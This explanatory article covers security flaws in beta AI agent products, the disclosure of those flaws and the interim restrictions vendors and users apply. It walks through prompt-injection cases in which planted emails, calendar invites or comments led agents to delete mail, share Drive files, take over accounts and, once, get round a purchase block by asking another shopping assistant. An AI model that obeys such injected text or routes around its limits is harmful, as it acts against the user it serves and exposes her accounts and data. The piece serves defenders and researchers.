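# Security flaws in beta AI agent products: how they are disclosed and what is switched off or restricted before a full fix

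## What is a beta AI agent, and why are its flaws hard to fix quickly?

An AI agent is a software product in which a language model takes actions, such as clicking, sending messages or running code, as well as answering questions. A beta is a release that its vendor calls unfinished; "research preview" and "experimental" mean much the same thing. Companies now sell beta agents that read mail, browse the web and act in customers' accounts, and security researchers regularly publish flaws in them before a full fix exists. Some of these flaws have no known full fix. Vendors and customers therefore have to decide what to switch off or restrict in the meantime, and the right choice depends on how the agent works and what caused the flaw.

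### An agent in the inbox

According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), a government agency, agents differ from chatbots because they have access to tools, data and memory, which lets them carry out actions over time, while a chatbot only gives advice. For example, a user might be signed in to her email, her company's shared documents and its messaging system in one browser, and want a summary of her unread email. With a chatbot, she would paste in the messages and get text back. If something in the messages misled the model, she would get a bad summary.

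A browser agent fetches the messages itself. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the AI company's extension for the Chrome browser takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in to see the page and decide what to do next. The software sends the model the page and the user's request, performs the action the model returns, and repeats this until the task is done. Summarizing the messages requires only opening and reading them, but because the browser is already signed in, the agent could also forward a message, share a document or post in the company chat.

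Suppose one of the unread messages comes from a stranger and contains a line, invisible to a human reader, telling the agent to share the salary spreadsheet with an outside address. If the agent obeys, the stranger has carried out a successful prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. Vendors have produced similar results in their own tests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked the agent in Atlas, the company's browser, for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports a test in which an email about "mailbox hygiene", posing as a request from the employer, led the agent to delete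 the user's mail without asking for confirmation.

In the inbox example, the agent used the user's access to the spreadsheet on behalf of a stranger who had none. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using authority that the person lacks. Hardy describes the original case in *The Confused Deputy*, from a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code) could write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep the two apart.

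How far the stranger gets depends partly on the approval mode, the setting that decides whether the agent asks the user before it acts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three:

- In "Manually approve", the user approves a plan that names the sites the agent may visit. The agent then works within the plan, and asks again before it goes to another site or takes certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file.
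- In "Automatically approve", the agent keeps working while an automated check reviews each action, blocks what it judges unsafe and sometimes pauses for the user.
- In "Skip all approvals", the agent does not pause and no automated check reviews its actions.

The second and third are autonomous modes, in which the agent acts without asking the user each time. In the inbox example, under a plan that named only the mail site, the agent would have to ask again before opening the spreadsheet, whereas in an autonomous mode it might not.

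The other limit is account scope, which is the set of accounts, sites, files and permissions that an agent can reach. Here it includes mail, documents and chat, although the task needs only mail. Since 1995, the same-origin policy in browsers has generally prevented one website from reading another's data, but an agent that works across sites can carry data between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. Vendors offer ways to narrow the scope. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a "logged out mode", in which the agent acts without the user's account credentials. This mode is suitable for looking up train times, but not for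 summarising an inbox, because that requires signing in.

### Two kinds of flaw

The international standard *Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC, 2018) defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that violates an implicit or explicit security policy. The causes it lists include coding errors and design oversights. Agents have vulnerabilities of both kinds, and the cause largely determines how quickly one can be fixed.

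Some flaws in agents are ordinary software bugs. In a browser extension, for example, the panel where the user types "summarise my inbox" passes that request as an internal message to the part that controls the browser. If that part never checks who sent a message, a hostile web page or another extension could send its own command, and the agent would carry it out without anyone having to fool the model. A programmer can fix this with a few lines of code that reject any sender not on a permitted list. The forged command then fails every time, and a tester can confirm it.

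Even a repair this small can take a while to do properly. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Analysis and Remediation* that a report often describes one route to a flaw when others exist, and that developers may have copied the faulty code into other products. It prefers a later, well-tested patch to a hurried one that causes new problems.

The stranger's email exploits the way a language model processes text, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a search box and a badly written site runs them. Developers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input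 so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model, however, receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give priority to real instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures can lower the odds of a successful attack, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection can be.

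OpenAI also considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", despite its commercial incentive to be more hopeful. It expects to keep making attacks harder and more expensive.

There is good evidence that attacks have become harder. When Anthropic began its pilot in August 2025, it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. The programmer Simon Willison, in his blog post *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". With the later model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured 7.6% under the old safeguards and 1.4% under improved ones, against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. By November 2026 the company was reporting a rate below 0.08%. These numbers come from different internal tests, so they do not form a single trend,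 and the latest test combines attack techniques already known to work. Anthropic warns that new techniques may emerge that its evaluations did not cover.

A low success rate also offers less protection when the attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is 0.08% and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.9992^1000, or about 55%. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and a vendor may notice a flood of them. But sending email costs almost nothing. The forged command, by contrast, fails no matter how many times the attacker tries it.

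### Full fix, interim mitigation and workaround

A full fix is a change that removes the cause of a flaw. An interim mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful while its cause remains. CERT/CC makes nearly the same distinction, using US Department of Defense definitions in which remediation eliminates a vulnerability and mitigation reduces its impact without eliminating it. A workaround is a change in how people set up or use the product that avoids exposure to the flaw without removing it. OASIS, a standards body, uses the word in this sense in its format for machine-readable security advisories.

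Other authorities use the words differently. According to CERT/CC's *Remediation Level*, the scoring standard CVSS, which rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, uses "workaround" for an unofficial solution from someone other than the vendor and "temporary fix" for a vendor's official workaround. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, counts configuration changes and other mitigating controls as possible remediations. A customer who reads that a vendor has "remediated" a flaw therefore cannot tell from that word alone whether the vendor has removed the cause.

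An interim mitigation is easy to mistake for a full fix. Suppose a researcher reports the email with the invisible line, and the vendor trains the model to resist it and announces a patch. When the researcher sends the same email again, the agent ignores it, as it would after a full fix. A differently worded email may still work, so the patch is an interim mitigation. OpenAI's December 2025 update to Atlas was also an interim mitigation. It included a model trained against a newly found class of attacks and stronger safeguards around that model. Anthropic was careful to describe its result with the mailbox-hygiene email as a defence against "this particular attack".

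Meanwhile, the user might sign out of documents and chat before she asks for a summary. This workaround prevents the theft of the spreadsheet, because the agent cannot share a file it cannot open. It does not protect her mail, which the agent can still forward or delete.

If the vendor adds the missing check on internal messages, it has fully fixed that bug and can truthfully say so in its release notes. A customer might then make the opposite mistake and conclude that the agent can now safely read mail from strangers, but the fix does not reduce that risk.

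David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes content from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had just read a stranger's email would lose the power to share company documents, and no wording could restore it. This comes closer to a full fix than any amount of training, because the protection no longer depends on the model's judgement. However, the model could still write a false summary, and the agent could no longer do some of the work people bought it for. CERT/CC regards switching off an affected feature as a stopgap until the full fix arrives, but nobody can say when there will be one for prompt injection.

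### What "beta" tells a buyer

The beta label is a warning about quality. Asana's page *MCP Server* describes a connector that gives AI assistants access to a customer's Asana projects. Its notice calls the product an "experimental beta tool", offers it "as is" and warns of bugs, errors or unexpected results, but does not mention attackers.

A buyer can't tell from the word "beta" how many people use a product or what it can access. Claude in Chrome, in which researchers found flaws in 2026, is still in beta in the Chrome browser, but every paid plan includes it, up to Enterprise. The permissions guide describes the same tool as "generally available" inside two other Anthropic products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code. A beta agent in a signed-in browser has the same access to the user's accounts as a finished one would. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension for medical information,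 financial accounts or work accounts that hold sensitive company data, which would include many office inboxes. It also holds users responsible for what the agent does in their browser. Whether a beta label changes the vendor's own legal duties is a separate question.

Vendors usually protect the early users of a beta by releasing it in stages. They start with few users and limit what the agent can do, before anyone has reported a particular flaw, and expand both as they gain confidence. Anthropic opened its pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, with a waiting list, and asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical. It blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites and made autonomous mode an experimental option that users had to choose. It knew at the time that attacks of a familiar type still succeeded in about one test in nine. Customers can also adopt agents in stages.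 The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks.

The restrictions loosen as the release widens, though the label may stay the same. Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta when it opened it to all Max subscribers, and later made it available on the other paid plans. The extension used to block financial sites outright, but now the agent asks permission first. In the version of the side panel that runs on Cowork, "Automatically approve" is now the default. Some features still start switched off. In organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, an administrator has to turn on the extension, which still cannot open any site until an administrator allows specific sites or changes the default policy.

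## Who has to be told about a flaw, and when?

In coordinated disclosure, the normal practice, a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI agent first reports it privately to the vendor. She publishes it after a fix, or on a date that she has agreed with the vendor or announced herself. Two international standards cover the vendor's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigation and repair inside the company. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, also describes the role of a coordinator, a neutral body that can help when a vendor does not answer or when a flaw affects many vendors. All three documents are voluntary, and companies set the details in their own policies.

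### From private report to publication

A researcher who finds that a browser extension fails to check who sent a command sends the vendor a private report with the steps to reproduce the flaw. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, she should also include the flaw's type and severity and any plans to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) aim to acknowledge a report within three business days.

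The vendor then tries to reproduce the flaw. A forged command is easy to reproduce because it works every time, but a prompt injection may work on one run and fail on the next, or work against only one version of the model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need to know the model's version, the product the user reached it through and the user's location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box, so a vendor can fail to reproduce a real flaw because the report lacks detail.

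The vendor may close the report at this point, because it regards the behaviour as intended or already knows about the flaw. Anthropic's bug bounty program pays for reports of flaws. In the program's rules in May 2026, the company said it was working on a broader fix for ways to bypass the prompt that asks users to approve commands in Claude Code, its programming agent. Researchers could still report new bypasses, but Anthropic would probably close those reports as duplicates.

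If the report passes review, the vendor rates the flaw's severity, often with a CVSS score, and uses the rating to decide how soon to fix it. Researchers and vendors often disagree about the rating. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Under the bounty rules for its own products, Anthropic treats reports on beta and research-preview releases as "non-core" for the first month.

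*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists the stages that follow writing the code for a repair: testing, sometimes a review by another company, delivery to users, and activation, which may need a restart. In an emergency, testing and delivery usually take the longest. Agents often combine a hosted model, which the vendor can change for everyone at once, with a browser extension, which each user's browser has to update separately.

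Finally, the vendor or another authorised body assigns a CVE, a public identifier that defenders use to track the vulnerability across products and tools. OpenAI often reserves the number once it has confirmed the flaw and keeps it private until disclosure. The vendor then publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and the remedy. The researcher publishes a technical account, sometimes a few weeks later to give users time to update.

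### Why hosted agents often get no CVE

A company's security team typically uses CVEs to find which installed programs need updates. A hosted service has no installed version to look up, and every customer gets the fix automatically when the vendor repairs the server. Cloud providers therefore used to say nothing about flaws in their hosted services.

Microsoft (2024) now issues CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, and its update guide has a column showing whether the customer needs to act. Google Cloud adopted a similar practice for critical flaws and tags those that exist only on hosted services, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation that assigns CVEs should do so if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if other parties have to act or assess their risk. Microsoft based its decision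 on the first "or", which makes either condition sufficient. The rules still leave room for discretion, since the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* define "should" as a recommendation.

OpenAI uses that discretion to assign CVEs for important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but generally not for server-side issues. Its policy excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour. A separate OpenAI programme accepts reports of attacker text that reliably hijacks a user's agent, even if the problem does not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability.

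Under rules like these, the missing check in the extension from the inbox example would get a CVE. The stranger's email with the invisible line probably would not if the vendor responded by retraining a model on its own servers, and a security team that relied on CVEs would then never hear about it.

The old reason for not disclosing flaws, that customers have nothing to do, also applies poorly to agents. Retraining is only an interim mitigation, so a customer might still want to disconnect the agent from shared documents or check whether anyone exploited the flaw before the vendor responded. Microsoft interprets the rules to mean that either need is a reason to assign a CVE, even though the software is hosted.

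### What happens to reports about AI products

Many AI companies have not told researchers where to report security flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compiled a list of 264 companies from the product lists that the market analyst Gartner publishes in nine AI categories. They searched bug bounty platforms, the standard contact files on websites, and each company's own pages, and found no disclosure channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) explicitly addressed AI security in their policies.

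In those policies, vendors accepted flaws defined by ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data, 91% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. In the study, 115 vendors, typically makers of generative AI applications, had policies that did not mention AI reports. A researcher who has hijacked one of these vendors' agents cannot tell in advance whether the company will treat her finding as a vulnerability. The sample also includes data-science and infrastructure companies, so the 36% is not a rate for agent vendors. A written policy is also weak evidence of how a company handles a report.

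*Your Mailbox Is Mine*, by Wu, Nan and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. The team tested 63 applications that read and manage email, using their own accounts and invented messages. Their emails misled the agent about the state of the mailbox, so that a harmful action looked like routine maintenance. They eventually hijacked all 63 applications, with each of six language models, and needed fewer than two attempts on average.

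Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to the 63 application vendors and to the makers of four software frameworks used to build such agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the vendors did. The reports led to 16 CVEs. None had a remedy when the study appeared, so Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers, the vendors' names and the text of the emails. They did publish a defence, in which ordinary code queries the mail provider to confirm that the mailbox is in the state the email claims, then checks that the proposed action fits the user's task. It stopped all 480 attacks in their test. Some reports were still under review, so the 45 vendors that had not acknowledged the risk did not necessarily ignore the warning. But researchers in this field should plan for the possibility that most vendors will not have confirmed a flaw by the time the research is ready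 to publish.

Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, so they may have to write the same report several times. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The number of fields to fill in ranged from seven on OpenAI's security form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

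Their proposal, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form with six required fields. They built it with partners including CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The form asks a few classifying questions first, then shows further fields only where they apply. It produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can download and send herself or have the system send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Sending it to them all at once would save reporters work and help a warning reach everyone whose product shares the flaw. But recipients would not have to reply, and each extra one is another organisation that knows about an unfixed flaw.

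### How long a vendor gets

Since vendors may be slow or silent, many finders set a deadline. The best-known one comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gave a vendor 90 days to release a patch, and if the vendor met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this on 13 November 2026 with a simpler rule, under which the team publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. The 90-day period will shrink in two steps.

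Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter periods for flaws it finds in other people's software, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed period.

| Finder | Default time before publication | Dated changes | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
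| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days if high or critical severity, 45 days otherwise | 7 days |
| OpenAI | None; usually waits for the vendor's consent | None | May publish without consent |

OpenAI may also publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if the vendor does not respond or has not acted diligently. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a vendor that is making progress.

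These policies cover flaws that the companies find in other vendors' products. The companies set themselves looser terms when outsiders report flaws in their own. Anthropic promises to respond promptly but sets no deadline for a fix, and it asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has given written notice. OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix and agrees a publication date only once it has a "solution or sufficient mitigation". The company that will give other vendors 30 days for a serious flaw has no equivalent deadline for its own agents. An outside researcher can set one, but she may lose the company's promise not to take legal action if she publishes without permission.

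Finders also miss their own deadlines. The security firm VulnCheck criticised Anthropic for leaving ten findings unpublished after 90 days. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports past the limit, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Silvanovich designed the new Project Zero rule partly to prevent deadlines from slipping like this. The team had been exchanging several messages with vendors over whether each bug counted as fixed, and it now finds too many bugs to keep doing so. It will still track fixes, but the disclosure date no longer depends on them.

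### Should researchers publish before there is a fix?

A fixed deadline makes some flaws public while they can still be exploited. One objection is that attackers also read advisories and may act before users do. Vendors also warned Project Zero that tight deadlines could make them prioritize its reports over more severe bugs reported by others, and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich partly accepted these objections and so shortened the deadline gradually.

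Those who favour early publication reply that users cannot protect themselves from a danger they do not know about, and that secrecy is useless if attackers already know. The strength of this reply depends on how often two people find the same bug. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a flaw while it is kept secret for 90 days is only about 1.4%.

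AI has probably made that estimate too low. Anthropic reports that it sees more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no rate. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

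Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records of known flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few records name the tool used to find the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Microsoft alone patched a record 1,413 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*).

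Fixes have not sped up to match. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026, but this is still longer than the 30 days that Project Zero and Anthropic plan to allow. Maintainers who receive reports in bulk have fallen furthest behind. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%, though some of the reports were recent.

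The evidence that attacks are coming sooner is mixed. Silvanovich argues that defenders should assume no delay between a patch and the first attack, because language models can work out the bug from the patch. In demonstrations, models have built working exploits from public patches within hours. Lbath and colleagues report that the security company Mandiant measured a mean of 63 days from patch to first observed attack in 2018 and 2019, and 5 days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was minus 7 days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. However, the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws shows no such acceleration. For flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of getting a CVE record, the median delay has stayed between 2 and 5 days each year since 2022. Attackers may not yet be using these models widely, or the catalogue may miss their attacks.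 The case for shorter deadlines therefore rests more on what models can do, and on flaws being rediscovered more often, than on a measured increase in the speed of attacks.

Almost all of these figures concern conventional software. The argument for early warning is stronger for agents because their users can disconnect an account, change the approval mode or stop using the product for a while, whereas the owner of a phone with a flaw in its image display code can do little except wait for the update. Prompt injection also has no known full fix, so if vendors say nothing until they have removed the cause, users could remain uninformed indefinitely.

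### Naming the switch without giving away the exploit

A notice can leave out some of what the researcher knows. Since July 2025, Project Zero has published a short entry within about a week of reporting a flaw. The entry names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The table in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* for 3 November 2026 includes reports the team had sent to Apple four days earlier. Such entries are of little help to attackers but contain no advice for users.

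An agent vendor can say more. For the extension with the missing check, it might write:

> A malicious web page can make our extension (version 2.3 and earlier) take actions you didn't request. We are preparing an update. Until you install it, turn the extension off in your browser's settings. Administrators can block it for all staff. If you used it after 3 March, check your sent mail and the sharing history of your documents.

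Customers can act on the notice immediately, even though it leaves out which internal message the web page imitates and what that message contains. For the stranger's email, the vendor could warn that messages from outside may cause the agent to share files, and advise users to disconnect their document storage, without quoting the attack. Asana, for example, did not need to explain how to exploit the flaw in its beta connector when it notified customers.

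Some risk remains because an attacker can learn from the notice which product to examine and roughly where to look, and every user's computer holds a copy of the extension's code. The vendor should therefore check that the off switch works before it publishes the notice, and release the update soon afterwards. An attacker has less to study when the flaw is in a hosted service.

Wu and colleagues could not offer this kind of help for particular products because they withheld the names of the applications. This avoided giving attackers a list of targets, but it also kept users from checking whether their own application was affected. The vendors could have told their own customers. A researcher with a flaw in an Anthropic product would face a further obstacle, since the company asks researchers not to reveal that a flaw exists, which rules out even a notice that only advises users to switch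 something off.

### What European law requires

EU law now requires manufacturers to report some flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold on the EU market. Its reporting duties, in Article 14, began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Companies like the 96 without a reporting channel will then have to create one if they sell covered products in the EU.

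A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification, including any measures that users can take, is due within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so it can be due before there is a full fix. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

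The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Where necessary, it must tell them how to reduce the harm. For an agent with no full fix, this amounts to a legal duty to tell users which feature or setting to switch off. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the national team may do so instead.

The duty applies only to "actively exploited" flaws, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in someone's system without permission. A researcher's demonstration on her own account does not count, so none of the 63 successful tests on email agents would have triggered a report by itself.

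A beta label protects a company only to a limited extent. Article 4 lets companies release unfinished software that does not comply with the Act, but only for the "limited period required for testing purposes". The software must carry a visible sign that it does not comply, and it may be released only for testing. An agent that has stayed in beta for a year while paying customers use it for daily work would be hard to fit within those terms. The article concerns whether countries may keep the software off the market, and it contains no exemption from reporting.

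Whether the Act covers a cloud agent depends on how the vendor supplies it, so two agents with the same flaw and the same access to a user's mail can carry different reporting duties. The Act covers browser extensions and desktop applications as products with digital elements. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. The hosted model behind an extension would normally meet that test. An agent that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act, although its provider may have duties under NIS2, the EU's separate cybersecurity directive for important services.

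## Is it a vulnerability if the agent works as designed?

Sometimes a vendor decides that a publicly disclosed flaw needs no fix because the agent worked as designed. Customers who restricted the agent while waiting for a fix must then keep the restriction indefinitely or accept the risk. In 2025 and 2026, the makers of five browser agents had to decide whether the same research called for a fix, and they did not all agree.

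### The PleaseFix research

Zenity, an Israeli company that sells security for AI agents, presented the research at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* explains the name as a play on ClickFix, a trick in which criminals use a fake error to persuade someone to run a harmful command as the fix. PleaseFix is a form of prompt injection in which the attacker tricks an agent instead of a person, by wording planted instructions so that they seem to be part of the user's task.

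In the attack on Claude in Chrome, the user asked the agent to summarize her recent mail, which included a message from the attacker. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that the agent then copied out the inbox, shared every file in her Google Drive with the attacker and helped the attacker take over her Slack, X and Claude accounts. On Comet, Perplexity's browser, a calendar invitation led the agent to read files on the user's computer and hand over the contents of an unlocked password manager.

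The attacks on Atlas began with a comment under a popular post on X. In one attack described in Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, a user asked the agent to sign her up for a newsletter, and it then sent phishing messages to all her WhatsApp contacts. In a second attack, the agent filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address. OpenAI's code blocked it from pressing the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's shopping assistant, which placed the order.

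Zenity also used agents to reach programs running on the user's machine. Through those programs, the agents in Comet and Chrome gave the attacker control of the computer, and the agent in Microsoft Edge corrupted a database. Another technique was to plant false entries in the browser's history, which the agents later treated as facts about the user. This led Gemini in Chrome to delete live servers from a cloud account.

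Zenity exaggerates when it advertises all of this as happening with "zero human intervention". In its own account of the Google Drive attack, the user approves a plan that includes Drive, and the history technique needs one click from the user or the agent. Zenity also had a commercial reason to make the findings sound dramatic. It announced a $125 million funding round that week, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

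Researchers outside Zenity have also demonstrated the underlying weakness. In the University of Washington study, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) carried out a full cross-site theft on Atlas. The other three agents that met the conditions for such an attack were Claude, Gemini and Comet.

### How the five vendors responded

According to Particle's *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, Zenity told Perplexity first, then Anthropic and OpenAI over the following three months.

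| Agent | When Zenity told the vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | 22 October 2025 | Blocked the agent's access to local files, and revised the block after Zenity got around it |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | First report closed as "informative"; second closed as a duplicate and ruled ineligible |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 11 January 2026 | Acknowledged on 17 February 2026; defences strengthened later |
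| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Before publication, no date given | Not reported separately |
| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | Before publication, no date given | Not reported separately |

CTech reports that some of the five vendors issued fixes while others called the behaviour intended functionality, but it does not name the vendors in the second group.

HackerOne, the platform that handles Anthropic's reports, labels a report "informative" if it contains useful information but does not call for a fix. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* says both of Zenity's reports received this label. According to Zenity Labs' own timeline, only the first report did. The second report covered the account takeovers. HackerOne closed it as a duplicate after one day, and two weeks later Anthropic said it was ineligible for the disclosure programme. Zenity gives no reasons for either decision and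 says the risks remained in August.

OpenAI's reply acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". Zenity Labs wrote in August that there was no patch, but did not blame OpenAI. Two days after the talk, Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian news article *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* that OpenAI had confirmed strengthening Atlas after Zenity's report and extending the same measures to the browser features of its ChatGPT app. Both accounts can be true, because stronger defences are an interim mitigation rather than a patch.

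OpenAI had already scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and was moving its users to ChatGPT's browser features, which also read web pages and act on them.

These companies fix ordinary bugs in the same products. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a bug in Gemini in Chrome that has a CVE, and Google fixed it before publication. The security firm Koi reported a missing check in the Claude extension one day before Zenity's first report, and Anthropic fixed the extension within three weeks. The difference in treatment therefore seems to come more from the kind of flaw than from a general reluctance to act.

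### Three other disputed reports

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something changes in a software project, and several companies offer agents that work inside it. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers, hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Each agent read text that outsiders could write, such as the title of a proposed change. Instructions in that text made the agents leak the project's keys and access tokens.

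All three vendors paid Guan for the reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical) and paid $100. GitHub first called the finding a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, but later paid $500. Accounts of Google's payment differ, and The Next Web calls the amount undisclosed. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE, although Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation.

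Anthropic also created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server, such as Asana's beta connector, is a program that offers a tool to the agent. When researchers reported a weakness in MCP servers, Anthropic described it as expected behaviour. That judgement covered only one design, since The Next Web also mentions three CVEs in a server that Anthropic wrote.

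Microsoft gave a more specific reason for rejecting a report from Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says that a file's name could carry instructions that Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, would follow. The attack did not work every time, and some of its steps needed the user's approval. In October 2025, after about two months, Microsoft decided that this was not a security vulnerability because it considered the behaviour consistent with the design of Workspace Trust, a code editor setting that lets users declare whether they trust a project folder. Tenable reproduced the attack later that month, and its advisory says that "a solution will not be released."

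### The two arguments

The vendors' replies and documents add up to an argument, though no single vendor has made all of it:

- The behaviour is the function the user asked for. An agent exists to read content and act on it with the user's access.
- The vendor has documented the risk.
- The user controls the setting that exposes her to it.

If all this is true, a successful attack is a risk that the user knowingly accepted, and the vendor has nothing to repair.

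Researchers mostly agree that the agents work as designed. Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, the summary of a talk by Zenity's co-founder, calls the behaviours "design choices, not vulnerabilities", and a few lines later presents PleaseFix as a new class of vulnerability. The researchers' argument is about what the vendor owes its customers:

- A vendor that chooses the defaults is responsible for what happens to people who keep them.
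- Documentation does not warn people who are already exposed.
- Without a CVE, defenders cannot find the flaw with their usual tools.

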